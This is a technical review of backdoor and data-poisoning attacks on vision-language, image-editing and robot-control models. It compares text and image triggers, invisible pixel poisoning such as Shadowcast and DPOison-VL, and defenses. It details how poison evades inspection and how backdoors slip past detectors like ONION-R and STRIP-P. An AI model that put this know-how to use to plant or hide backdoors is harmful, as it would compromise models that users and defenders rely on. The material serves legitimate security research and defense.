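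| | Sentence | 100 | 99.6 | 100 | 18.2 | 99.6 |
| | Patch | 5.2 | 0 | 37.2 | 19.9 | 3.0 |
| | Waves | 14.0 | 0 | 34.6 | 23.4 | 4.5 |
| | Blended picture | 64.3 | 29.9 | 69.0 | 36.3 | 72.2 |

For four of the five goals, both text triggers worked at least 98% of the time on both models. The patch did even worse than its jailbreak figures suggest. The same LLaVA-1.5 model complied with 26.1% of harmful requests when the patch was absent, so the patch added only six percentage points. The *BackdoorVLM* team concluded that text triggers are far more reliable than image triggers. (Models also relied mostly on the text when the attacker planted a trigger in both channels.)

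Swapping one concept for another was harder than forcing a refusal in both channels. The trigger word worked about three times in four, and the blended picture worked better than the trigger sentence on both models. The swap was probably harder because most of a poisoned answer about a car is still correct, so the model learns the swap from only a few tokens, while it learns a forced refusal from every token. The team also kept clean samples about cars in the training data so that the model would make the swap only when the trigger was present.

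The choice of channel barely affected normal performance. LLaVA-1.5's score on ordinary questions about pictures fell from 76.7 before fine-tuning to about 75 afterwards with either kind of trigger, so an owner who checks only clean accuracy would miss both.

### Larger triggers and more poison

The comparison used the same models, clean data, number of poisoned samples and training settings for text and image triggers, but it did not match the size of the triggers. The patch covers 0.8% of the image at LLaVA-1.5's input size, while the trigger word is one of seven words when added to a question such as "What is stopped at the intersection?"

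The choice of image trigger can matter more than the choice of channel. Replacing the patch with the blended picture raised LLaVA-1.5's forced refusals from 0% to 97.3%, and switching to a text trigger added only 2.7 points. Another method replaced the user's entire picture with a fixed one and reached refusal rates of 99.9% on LLaVA-1.5 and 94.9% on Qwen2.5-VL. Trigger size can't fully explain these results, because the wave pattern also covered the whole picture and mostly failed. On Qwen2.5-VL, text still beat the blended picture by 36 points for refusals and 70 points for added sentences.

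The team then repeated the image attacks on LLaVA-1.5 with about 1,000 poisoned samples, a rate of 5%. The patch now succeeded 99.0% of the time for refusals, 98.3% for added sentences and 99.7% for jailbreaks. It swapped cars for bananas in 71.7% of cases, close to the 73.0% the trigger word achieved at the lower poisoning rate, and produced the Mona Lisa in 65.4%. The wave pattern's success rate for refusals rose from 0% to 98.8%.

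The trigger appears to be the same at both rates, since *BackdoorVLM* describes a single patch design and presents the 5% runs as a repeat with more poison. Something else may have varied slightly, because the paper reports two sets of results for the patch at 5% with the vision encoder frozen, and they don't quite agree. The second set has 64.8% for the banana swap and 59.5% for the Mona Lisa, and its clean captioning scores are also a few points higher. But differences of six or seven points can't explain a jump from 0% to 99%.

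Longer training also made the patch more effective. With the poisoning rate still at 1%, its success rose quickly over five passes for goals that concern the answer's wording, but it stayed unreliable for goals that concern what the picture shows. Extra passes only repeat the same 200 poisoned samples, so the poisoning rate alone doesn't determine whether a trigger works.

With 200 poisoned samples each, a word is a much better trigger than a small patch. To cause refusals as reliably with the patch as with the word, an attacker needs more samples, but no more than 1,000. How many times more is unknown because no text trigger was tested at a poisoning rate below 1%.

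### Which parts of the model learn the trigger

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, argue that backdoors are easier to plant through text because the vision encoder is large and developers usually freeze it. An image trigger also has to survive cropping and color changes during training. The freezing argument suggests that image triggers should work poorly whenever the encoder is frozen. The *BackdoorVLM* experiments can test this because they planted the patch in LLaVA-1.5 at a 5% poisoning rate while training different parts of the model. LoRA, used in the last two rows, is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

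| Parts trained | Refusal | Added sentence | Jailbreak | Car to banana | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8 | 86.8 | 97.1 | 41.4 | 85.6 |
| Language model | 99.6 | 91.6 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 45.7 |
| Language model and projector | 99.3 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 64.8 | 59.5 |
| Everything | 99.9 | 100 | 99.7 | 77.1 | 98.4 |
| Language model and projector, LoRA | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 82.3 | 93.6 |
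| Everything, LoRA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 21.1 | 99.9 |

When only the language model could change, the patch still produced refusals 99.6% of the time, so the original encoder and projector must have passed on enough information for the language model to recognize the patch. At 1%, the language model probably received the same information but had too few examples to learn to refuse in response.

Freezing the encoder did matter for the Mona Lisa attack, which succeeded 85.6% of the time when only the encoder was trained and 45.7% when only the language model was. A modified encoder can output features of a different picture, while a language model has to learn to disregard hundreds of correct image vectors. The banana swap showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because it depends on changing one word in an otherwise accurate sentence. The training method also matters, since with LoRA the Mona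 Lisa attack succeeded 93.6% of the time even though the encoder was frozen.

More control over training did not necessarily help the attacker. BadVision, a published attack that trains the vision encoder with its own procedure, produced the Mona Lisa 52.7% of the time, less often than poisoned data alone did when the encoder was trainable. BadToken, which adds special loss terms, made the banana swap in 25.7% of cases with the trigger and 20.3% without it, so the trigger added only 5.4 percentage points.

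All these runs used 5% poison. The team did not train the vision encoder at 1% poison or plant a text trigger with the language model frozen, so it remains unknown how much of text's early lead comes from freezing the vision encoder. The distinction may not matter much to a defender, because instruction fine-tuning commonly freezes the encoder, and a rare word is then the easier trigger to plant, whether or not text is inherently more vulnerable.

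### Poison that looks like clean data

The attacks described so far leave evidence in the training data. Anyone who reads the samples can spot "BadMagic", and a refusal to answer an ordinary question looks wrong even if the trigger is in the picture. An attacker can avoid both problems by hiding the poison in small pixel changes and pairing the image with a correct description.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, did this to make a model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. They started from photos of Biden and captions that named him, then changed the pixels of each photo to solve

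$$\min_{x_p}\;\|F(x_p)-F(x_o)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x_p-x_d\|_\infty\le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

Here $x_d$ is the Biden photo, $x_p$ its altered version, $x_o$ a photo of Trump and F the vision encoder. The constraint allows each color value to change by at most 8 steps out of 255. A person still sees Biden next to a caption about Biden, but the encoder's output for the altered photo is close to its output for Trump. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the language model to generate "Biden" when it receives Trump's features. Ordinary photos of Trump then cause the error, so no trigger is needed.

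Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean samples with the vision encoder frozen. Adding 50 poisoned samples, a rate of 1.4%, made the model identify Trump as Biden in more than 95% of new photos. With the same number of poisoned samples, it mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. Freezing the encoder probably helped the attack, because the features the attacker targeted did not change during training.

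The attack also worked on descriptions, making models present junk food as healthy in answers that human raters found coherent. Poison made with a different vision-language model was weaker but still worked in most cases, so the attacker doesn't always need the victim's encoder.

In *BackdoorVLM*, however, Shadowcast had a 0% success rate at making either model describe cars as bananas, using 200 poisoned samples. *BackdoorVLM* explains that Xu and colleagues designed Shadowcast for swaps between similar things, such as two politicians or two warning lights. Another likely reason is that the training pictures came largely from COCO, where cars are common. Shadowcast has no trigger to separate poisoned cases from clean ones, so every correctly described car in the training data weakens the attack. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect in CLIP, where links to pictures of people were the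 hardest to plant. The 0% result shows that Shadowcast depends heavily on the choice of concepts, but it is weak evidence about other image attacks.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, moved the idea to a later training stage, direct preference optimization (DPO). The data for this stage are pairs of answers to the same question, of which one is marked as better. Training reduces the loss

$$L=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}$$

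where $y^+$ is the better answer, $y^-$ the worse one, and $p_0$ the probability before this stage. The margin m grows when the model shifts toward the better answer more than toward the worse one. The function σ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the margin counts.

In a poisoned pair, the picture shows Biden, the better answer says Biden and the worse answer says Trump. Everything is correct except for invisible pixel changes. To find them, the attacker compares two gradients:

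1. The first shows how the model's parameters affect its preference for the correct answer on ordinary photos of Trump.
2. The second shows how they affect the training loss on the poisoned pair.

Training moves the parameters against the second gradient. If the two gradients point the same way, that step also makes the correct answer for Trump less likely. The attacker adjusts the pixels to align the gradients, then keeps the pairs with the largest predicted effect. The attack requires the victim's starting weights, which are public for many models.

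Jian and Yang tested three mistakes on Qwen3-VL-2B, with 12,283 clean pairs. The table gives the success rate in percent, with the poisoning rate in the heading.

| Poison | Trump as Biden (2%) | Red car as blue (5%) | Red traffic light as green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel changes | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Shadowcast's feature matching | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| DPOison-VL | 79.8 | 66.5 | 98.0 |
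| Swapped preference labels | 83.8 | 64.0 | 98.5 |

The last row is the most useful for comparing channels. In that attack, the attacker leaves the pictures unchanged and marks the wrong answer as the better one, which a careful reader could notice. At the same poisoning rate and on the same model, the hidden pixel changes came within four points of that attack's success on every task, so hiding the attack in the image barely reduced its success. The pictures differed, however, because the label attack used photos of the target itself.

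Shadowcast's method did badly here even on its own Trump and Biden photos, which Jian and Yang attribute to the finer distinctions between answers in preference training. Their own attack was also weaker when they reused the altered images on three other models. It succeeded between 12.5% and 59% of the time, compared with 0.5% or less for the same pairs with unaltered images. Their evidence that the changes are invisible is less direct than their evidence that the attack works, because they relied on measures of image similarity and on a commercial model, GPT-6-luna, to check that the altered images kept their meaning.

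### Backdoors with plausible answers

Even if poisoned training data goes unnoticed, a model that inserts the same sentence into every triggered answer is easy to catch. In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) built a backdoor whose answers change with the image. The trigger is faint random noise, like the noise a camera produces in poor light. When it is present, the model ignores the user's question and answers a hidden one, such as "What colors are most prominent in this image?"

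Tran and Nguyen assume that a malicious company trains and distributes the model. The company first fine-tunes a "teacher" copy to answer the hidden question about noisy pictures. It then trains a "student" copy to give the same answers when the prompt contains the user's question instead. The student also learns to match the teacher's token probabilities and to attend to the same regions of the picture.

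On OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures, the backdoor succeeded 73.1% of the time in BLIP, a small vision-language model, 68.5% in BLIP-2 and 43.1% in LLaVA. An answer counted as a success if it was close enough in meaning to the expected answer to the hidden question. Older attacks did nearly as well when Tran and Nguyen gave them the same hidden question, and the best scored 72.7% on BLIP. The attack is therefore new mostly in its goal rather than its training method. The fine-tuning data contained as many poisoned samples as clean ones, so these figures aren't comparable with results at a 1% poisoning rate.

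### What defenses catch

Tran and Nguyen also adapted two older defenses, one for text and one for images. ONION was designed to find odd trigger words in prompts. It removes one word at a time and measures the change in perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. If removing a word lowers perplexity sharply, that word is suspect. Their version, ONION-R, applies the test repeatedly to the model's answers. It reduced the success rate of TrojVLM from 98.2% to 1.8% and that of VLOOD from 93.2% to 2.9%. Both attacks insert a fixed phrase into the answer, and ONION-R deletes it. Because the defense works on the answer, it should catch such a phrase whether the trigger was in the text or the image.

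STRIP-P adapts STRIP, a detection method from image classification. It blends a suspect picture with five others in turn. The model's answers about a clean picture should change, while a strong trigger keeps producing the same answer. STRIP-P separated nearly all poisoned pictures from clean ones for Shadowcast and for AnyDoor, another image backdoor. The Shadowcast result needs caution because Tran and Nguyen classify Shadowcast as an attack with a noise trigger, while the original attack by Xu and colleagues works on unaltered pictures when the model is in use, so there is no trigger to detect then.

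Phantasia got past ONION-R, which removed nothing because the answers read naturally. STRIP-P caught the backdoor when the hidden question called for a different kind of answer from the user's request, such as two words instead of a full caption. It missed the backdoor when both called for the same kind of answer, so a careful attacker can avoid detection.

Defenses that clean the training images gave mixed results. Shadowcast survived JPEG compression in three of four tasks. In Jian and Yang's tests, JPEG compression kept Qwen3-VL-2B from learning to call red cars blue, even at high poisoning rates, but the attacks on Trump photos and traffic lights still worked with enough poisoned data. Random cropping and resizing also failed to stop those two attacks. At a 3% poisoning rate, the model still identified Trump as Biden about 90% of the time.

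Filtering did worse. Jian and Yang ran three outlier detectors on the features of the training images and discarded the 10% that looked most suspicious. The best detector caught 12.9% of the poisoned images, compared with the 10% that random selection would have caught, and the other two caught about 1% or less.

*BackdoorVLM* didn't test defenses, so there are no matching results for text triggers in these models. ONION was made to find rare words like "BadMagic". An ordinary sentence about a 3D movie would probably be harder to flag, and it worked as well as the rare word for four of the five goals.

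### Who can reach each channel

Someone who contributes complete samples to a public dataset can poison the images or the text, but someone who only posts photos can poison only the images. The same limit applies to people trying to protect their own photos. *DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies a stranger who collects someone's photos, writes descriptions that name the person and their relatives, and fine-tunes a model on the pairs. The owner can alter the photos before posting them but has no control over the descriptions. The paper's method therefore makes invisible changes to the photos so that the model learns less about the person.

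Access also matters when the model is in use. Someone who wants to jailbreak a chatbot can type the trigger themselves, so a text trigger is the simplest choice. An attacker targeting another person can deliver an image trigger more easily, either in a photo that the person uploads or as a physical object in front of a camera. Shadowcast and DPOison-VL don't need a delivered trigger, because they take effect when the victim asks an ordinary question about an ordinary picture.

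Wang and colleagues combine the advantages of both channels. They start with a model that already contains a text backdoor, then alter a picture until the vision encoder and projector produce a vector close to that of the trigger word. The picture can then set off the backdoor without further training. The attacker needs the trigger word and the model's weights, but doesn't have to change the victim's prompt.

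## Triggers planted in two channels at once

An attacker who supplies whole training samples can put a trigger word in the text and a trigger pattern in the picture of the same sample. In most experiments, the model learns the word and ignores the pattern, so adding the pattern doesn't strengthen the backdoor unless the attacker also adds samples that force the model to use both. These experiments compare the channels on unusually equal terms because both triggers appear in the same poisoned samples and the same training run, although one trigger may still be easier to detect than the other.

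### Dividing the credit between two triggers

*When One Modality Rules Them All* named this outcome "backdoor modality collapse" in March 2026. The experiments used InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a text instruction, fine-tuned on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Each of the three trigger pairs combined an object in the picture with words in the text: a white box with "mignneko", eyeglasses with "anonymous", and a stop sign with "latte coffee". The model was fine-tuned to return the portrait unchanged for clean samples and a picture of the attacker's choice, such as a cat, for poisoned ones.

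After training, the team ran each test portrait through the editor under four conditions: with no trigger, with the image trigger, with the text trigger and with both. They gave each output a score v, which is its similarity to the attacker's picture minus its similarity to the correct output, as measured by CLIP. The interaction between the triggers is

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{text}) - v(\text{image}) + v(\text{none})$$

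The formula adds v(none) because subtracting both single-trigger scores removes the starting level one time too many. A value of zero means the effects of the two triggers add up, and a negative value means the pair achieves less than the sum of their separate effects.

To divide the credit, the team used the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages what each player contributes over every order in which the players could join. Two triggers can join in only two orders, so the formulas are short:

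$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac12\,[v(\text{image})-v(\text{none})] + \tfrac12\,[v(\text{both})-v(\text{text})]$$

$$\phi_{\text{text}} = \tfrac12\,[v(\text{text})-v(\text{none})] + \tfrac12\,[v(\text{both})-v(\text{image})]$$

The two credits add up to the full effect, v(both) − v(none), and each includes half of the interaction, I. So the image trigger's effect is its credit minus I/2 when it appears alone, and its credit plus I/2 when the text trigger is already present.

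### Text takes nearly all the credit

The team poisoned the data in two ways. In joint poisoning at 5% (which they call AND), 5% of the samples contain both triggers. In either-or poisoning at 5% (OR), 5% contain only the text trigger, 5% only the image trigger and 5% both, so 15% of the samples are poisoned in total. Every poisoned sample has the attacker's picture as its output. Despite the name AND, the editor can't learn from joint poisoning that both triggers are necessary, because no training sample pairs a single trigger with a normal output.

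The table gives the results at 5%. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Image trigger | Poisoning | Credit to text | Credit to image | Interaction | Effect of image alone | Effect of image added to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box | Joint | 0.9532 | 0.0045 | −0.0086 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| | Either-or | 0.9743 | 0.0060 | −0.0089 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Eyeglasses | Joint | 0.8907 | 0.1063 | −0.2185 | 0.216 | −0.003 |
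| | Either-or | 0.7376 | 0.1200 | −0.2174 | 0.229 | 0.011 |
| Stop sign | Joint | 1.0033 | 0.0048 | −0.0101 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| | Either-or | 0.9280 | 0.0043 | −0.0094 | 0.009 | 0.000 |

The team also tested poisoning rates of 1% and 10%, for 18 settings in all. Text received most of the credit in every setting, and the interaction was always negative. In 15 of the 18, adding the image trigger to the text trigger changed the score by 0.003 or less. The largest gain was 0.067, for the eyeglasses with 10% either-or poisoning.

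The image triggers did work when the team trained them without a text trigger. The white box succeeded 78% of the time, the stop sign 70% and the eyeglasses 61%, compared with 99.6% for each text trigger. An image trigger's strength on its own doesn't predict its share of the credit, since the eyeglasses were the weakest alone but received the most credit in a pair.

The clean task may have favored text triggers. The editor had to reproduce clean portraits exactly, whatever their captions said, so the text channel was free to carry a trigger. The settings that control how strongly each channel influences the editor could also change the split. These results come from one editor and one set of faces, but vision-language models show a similar imbalance.

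### The same formula in vision-language models

*BackdoorVLM* included four attacks that planted triggers in both channels, at the same 1% poisoning rate as its single triggers. The simplest combined the word "BadMagic" with the patch of random noise. Dual-Key put "Consider" at the start of the instruction and an optimized patch in the center of the picture. VL-Trojan used the string "zbw" and a different optimized patch. A simplified version of the MABA attack put symbols around words and blended a pattern into important parts of the picture.

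For forced refusals on LLaVA-1.5, the image trigger added nothing. The word and the noise patch together succeeded 100% of the time, the word alone 100% and the patch alone 0%, so the interaction was zero. When the attack swapped cars for bananas, the word alone succeeded less often, so the image could add more. The table gives success rates in percent on LLaVA-1.5, with the interaction in percentage points.

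| Attack | Goal | Text | Image | Both | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and noise patch | Car to banana | 74.2 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Dual-Key | Car to banana | 22.6 | 9.7 | 36.4 | 1.0 | +5.1 |
| VL-Trojan | Car to banana | 66.2 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Simplified MABA | Car to banana | 47.7 | 8.3 | 62.5 | 0.1 | +6.6 |
| Dual-Key | Mona Lisa | 97.0 | 8.8 | 98.4 | 0.0 | −7.4 |

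For Dual-Key's banana swap, the interaction is 36.4 − 22.6 − 9.7 + 1.0 = 5.1. The credits are:

- **Text:** half of (22.6 − 1.0) plus half of (36.4 − 9.7), or 24.15 points.
- **Image:** half of (9.7 − 1.0) plus half of (36.4 − 22.6), or 11.25 points.

The credits for the two triggers add up to 35.4 points, the difference between using both triggers and using neither. The image trigger gets 32% of the credit, compared with about 0.5% for the white box in the editor under joint poisoning at 5%.

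All four attacks also had a positive interaction for the banana swap on Qwen2.5-VL, between 2.8 and 8.8 points. These effects are small, given that two nearly identical sets of runs in the same paper differed by six or seven points. But all eight interactions have the same sign, so the two triggers probably help each other a little on this task.

### Why a strong trigger makes the interaction negative

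A success rate can't exceed 100%, which limits the interaction:

$$I \le 100 - v(\text{text}) - v(\text{image}) + v(\text{none})$$

If the text trigger always succeeds on its own and the model never misbehaves without a trigger, the interaction can't be positive, and it must be negative if the image trigger ever works alone. In Dual-Key's Mona Lisa attack, even a combined trigger that succeeded every time would have given an interaction of 100 − 97.0 − 8.8 + 0 = −5.8.

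A better baseline is two triggers that work independently. If they succeed with probabilities p and q, at least one succeeds with probability p + q − pq, so the interaction is −pq. For the Mona Lisa attack, independence would give a combined success rate of 97.3% and an interaction of −8.5 points. The actual figures were slightly better, at 98.4% and −7.4 points. For the banana swap, the combined rate under independence would be about 30%, and Dual-Key reached 36.4%.

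The editor's similarity score also has a ceiling, because no output can be closer to the attacker's picture than the picture itself. With the eyeglasses pair and joint poisoning at 5%, the text trigger alone raised the score by 1.000, the image trigger alone by 0.216, and both together by 0.997. The interaction is therefore −0.219, which almost exactly cancels the image trigger's effect. The team suggested that negative interactions reflect redundancy or interference, and redundancy fits these numbers better. In the example pictures they examined, the image trigger succeeded only where the text trigger also did.

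### Why text usually wins

One possible cause is that models learn the text trigger first. *BackdoorVLM* tracked the word and noise patch through five passes over the training data. After one pass, the pair succeeded nearly 100% of the time for almost every goal, and the word alone did about as well. The patch alone stayed near zero throughout. When the same patch was planted without the word, its success rate rose quickly over five passes for some goals. The word therefore seems to keep the model from learning the patch, probably because the model can already predict the attacker's response from the word, which leaves little error to correct.

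Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that channels can compete in this way without any attack. They analyzed a simple classifier with one encoder per channel, which adds the encoders' outputs together. Let Γ measure how well an encoder has picked up the pattern of a given class in its own channel. Early in training, it grows roughly as

$$\Gamma_{t+1} \approx \Gamma_t + \eta A\,\Gamma_t^{\,q-1},\qquad q\ge 3$$

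Here η is the learning rate, A is roughly constant and q depends on the encoder's design. Γ grows faster as it increases, so a small initial difference between channels becomes a large one. Suppose q is 3, A is the same for both channels, and their Γ values start at 0.010 and 0.009. If the training steps are small, the first channel reaches 1 when the second is only at about 0.08. The classifier then begins to get the class right, its loss falls, and the second channel learns little more about that class.

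The channel with the stronger signal tends to win, but the random starting values always give the other some chance. In an accompanying experiment on classifying items from pictures and text, joint training left the image encoder with zero accuracy on some classes that an image-only model had partly learned.

If a backdoor is treated as one more class, the theory predicts that the text trigger will usually dominate, because a trigger word always gives the model the same token, while a patch's features can change with the picture around it. But the proof covers networks trained from random starting values, while the editor and both vision-language models start from pretrained parts.

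The text-shortcut theory also fits joint poisoning better than either-or poisoning, whose results it can't fully explain. Under joint poisoning, an editor that responds only to the text trigger can get every poisoned sample right. Under either-or poisoning, the same editor gets a third of the poisoned samples wrong, because they contain only the image trigger. InstructPix2Pix still mostly failed to respond to the image trigger, even though it had learned the same triggers in image-only training.

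*When One Modality Rules Them All* offers two hypotheses of its own. The first is that text produces stronger and more consistent gradients. The second is that image and text features are imperfectly aligned. They differ in size and statistics, so training may discard fine image details, including the trigger, because they are harder to match with text. The second hypothesis fits InstructPix2Pix poorly, because the source picture enters that network's first layer directly and its features never have to match word vectors.

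In vision-language models, image vectors and word vectors share a space, so Wang and colleagues' altered pictures can set off a text backdoor. On Gemma-3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, switching to the image channel raised the attack's success rate by up to 330%. An image can therefore deliver a very clear trigger if an attacker optimizes it to do so, but we can infer little from this about how well an ordinary patch lines up with text.

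The editor experiments showed that the image triggers can work, but they didn't test the two hypotheses separately. Researchers could do so by comparing the gradients from the two channels during training, or by planting the image trigger first and adding the text trigger later. The strongest evidence about causes comes from an older attack designed to prevent the collapse.

### Making both triggers necessary

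In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) wanted a backdoor that activates only when both triggers are present, so that ordinary users would be less likely to set it off by accident. Their models answered questions about pictures using features from a frozen object detector, which picks out 36 regions per picture. The text trigger was the word "consider" at the start of the question, and the image trigger was a small square patch in the center of the picture. The planted answer was "wallet".

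When every poisoned sample contained both triggers, the models learned to respond to the word alone. Walmer and colleagues therefore split the poisoned samples into three equal groups. One group contained both triggers and the answer "wallet". The other two contained only the word or only the patch, and kept the correct answer. A model that responds to the word alone gets the word-only samples wrong, so training pushes it to respond only when the patch is also present.

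It can do so only if the patch remains detectable in the output of the object detector, which was not trained to recognize colored squares. Walmer and colleagues addressed this by adjusting the patch's pixels until the detector reported a chosen object there, such as purple flowers. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over eight models per setting, with 1% of the data poisoned in total.

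| Patch | Single-trigger samples included | Both triggers | Word alone | Patch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain magenta | No | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain magenta | Yes | 78.5 | 22.7 | 0.1 |
| Optimized | No | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.0 |
| Optimized | Yes | 98.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The backdoor works as intended with the optimized patch and the single-trigger samples. If we assume a success rate of zero without triggers, the interaction is about +97 points, and the credit splits almost evenly between text (49.6 points) and image (48.7 points).

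The other rows show that the attack needs both changes, because the optimized patch makes the image trigger detectable and the single-trigger samples make it necessary. The optimized patch worked about as well without a text trigger as the full pair did, so it was easy for the models to learn. But without the single-trigger samples, the models still relied on the word. With those samples but a plain patch, they often failed to distinguish images with the patch from those without it. Poisoning more data was a poor substitute for optimizing the patch. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the optimized pair succeeded 91.1% of the time and the word alone 1.3%.

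### Results in newer models

*BackdoorVLM* tests the same remedy on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. For each sample with both triggers, it adds one with only the text trigger and one with only the image trigger, both with normal answers. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for forced refusals before and after this change.

| Model | Attack | Text alone, before | Both, before | Text alone, after | Both, after |
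|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Word and noise patch | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.1 | 81.7 |
| | VL-Trojan | 100.0 | 100.0 | 9.3 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Word and noise patch | 99.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| | VL-Trojan | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.8 | 98.4 |

VL-Trojan on LLaVA-1.5 gives the clearest evidence that a model can fail to learn a trigger it is able to learn. Before the change, the patch had no effect on refusals. Afterwards, the success rate was 9.3% without the patch and 98.8% with it. Since the patch was the same, learning it must have been unnecessary before the change.

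The noise patch failed on LLaVA-1.5 for a different reason. If the model can't detect the patch, a sample with both triggers looks the same as one with only the word. Half of those samples have the attacker's response and half have a normal one, so the model can only guess which to give. With the word alone, the attack's success rate ranged from 20% for jailbreaks to 79% for refusals. Adding the patch raised it by less than five points for every goal.

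In Qwen2.5-VL, a text trigger even helped the model learn an image trigger. At the same 1% rate, the noise patch by itself produced refusals only 5.2% of the time. In the two-trigger design, adding the patch to the word raised refusals from 9.8% to 93.6%. This is probably because the model has to detect the patch only in the few hundred samples that contain the word, instead of in the whole training set.

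The remedy usually lowered the attacker's success rate with both triggers. In the worst case for the attacker, jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.5 with the word and noise patch, it fell from 99.9% to 24.0%. Banana swaps also remained unreliable, succeeding 16% to 63% of the time across the two models.

With more triggers, the attacker needs more kinds of samples that contain only some of them. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* that n triggers, each tied to its own part of the input, have 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations, or two for a pair and six for a set of three. In a text-only test with one trigger in the instruction and one in the message to classify, their backdoor succeeded 100% of the time with both triggers and less than 2.06% of the time with an incomplete set. The method can still fail in other systems. In *When Backdoors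 Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) report a robot-arm experiment in which it worked on one dataset (79% with both triggers, 0% with one) but not on another (43% and 46%).

### Searching both channels for a backdoor

A backdoor that needs both triggers is harder to detect. One common check is to search for a change that makes the model give the same answer to many clean inputs. If the search easily finds one, the model probably has a backdoor. A search through only one channel can miss a backdoor that needs both, because the other trigger is absent.

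*TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Walmer and colleagues' collection of more than 800 clean and backdoored models. Detection was measured by AUC, the probability that a detection method ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. On two-trigger backdoors, the best earlier single-channel methods reached about 0.6, and a joint search through both channels reached 0.92. The image part of the search used the object detector's output features instead of pixels, because the object detector often discarded the patches that a pixel search produced.

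A two-channel backdoor that the word alone can set off should be easier to find, because a text search could recover the word. Adding a second trigger makes a backdoor harder to detect only if the attacker has made both triggers necessary.

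## Backdoors in robot-control, audio and video models

Text triggers don't have the same clear advantage in robot-control models that they have in vision-language models. A trigger word works better than a visual trigger for making the robot carry out a different task from start to finish, but a visual trigger works better when the attacker wants one sudden movement and can poison only a few demonstrations. In classifiers that combine video with sound, which channel is easier to attack depends on where the model joins the two.

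### From camera pictures to movements

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera pictures, a typed instruction and, in many designs, the current positions of the robot's joints. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, describe the usual cycle:

1. Separate encoders turn the pictures, the instruction and the joint positions into vectors.
2. A fusion module combines the vectors.
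3. An action decoder turns the result into a movement, such as a small shift and rotation of the robot's hand and a command to open or close the gripper.
4. The robot moves, its cameras and joint sensors supply new readings, and the cycle repeats.

Developers train a robot-control model to imitate demonstrations, which often come from a person steering the robot. As in instruction fine-tuning, the loss compares the model's output with a target, but the target is the demonstrated action instead of a written response. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to the images, the instruction or the joint positions in some demonstrations and replaces the actions in them with ones the attacker chose. The instruction usually stays the same for the whole task, while the images and joint positions change at every step.

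Robot-control models differ in how they produce actions. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, divides the range of each action value into 256 intervals and predicts an interval the way a language model predicts a word. Another model, π0, turns random noise into a smooth sequence of movements.

### Replacing the whole task

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared text and visual triggers meant to make a robot ignore its instruction and perform a complete action sequence chosen by the attacker. The text trigger was the word "magic" between asterisks, and the visual trigger was a popcorn container in the scene. Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of the demonstrations and tested three models in LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of ten tasks each. The table gives success rates in percent.

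| Model | Trigger | Object | Spatial | Goal | LIBERO-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Text | 100.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 47.0 | 86.4 |
| | Visual | 98.9 | 79.3 | 5.3 | 17.9 | 50.4 |
| | Both | 100.0 | 90.0 | 92.2 | 19.2 | 75.4 |
| SpatialVLA | Text | 83.3 | 81.0 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 58.7 |
| | Visual | 64.4 | 67.8 | 47.7 | 7.2 | 46.8 |
| | Both | 87.8 | 53.3 | 44.4 | 21.0 | 51.6 |
| π0-fast | Text | 88.9 | 76.4 | 11.7 | 43.0 | 55.0 |
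| | Visual | 75.6 | 62.2 | 2.2 | 26.0 | 41.5 |
| | Both | 56.7 | 82.2 | 10.0 | 44.0 | 48.2 |

Across all models and suites, the text trigger succeeded 66.68% of the time, the visual trigger 46.21% and the two together 58.40%. Text beat the visual trigger in all 12 combinations of model and suite, by 1 to 95 percentage points. The largest gap was for OpenVLA on the Goal suite, and excluding it reduces the average gap from 20 points to 14. The tasks in that suite differ in what the robot has to achieve rather than in the objects or their layout, so the model has to use the instruction. That may be why OpenVLA learned the trigger word so much better there, although π0-fast learned neither trigger well on the same suite.

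Adding the popcorn container to the trigger word lowered the success rate in seven combinations and raised it in four. Li and colleagues attribute the lower average to interaction between the channels during training, but part of the difference may be noise. For π0-fast on the Object suite, the paper reports 56.7% for the two-trigger attack in one place and 43.3% in another, apparently for the same setup. The trigger word alone outperforms the visual trigger alone more consistently than it outperforms the two together.

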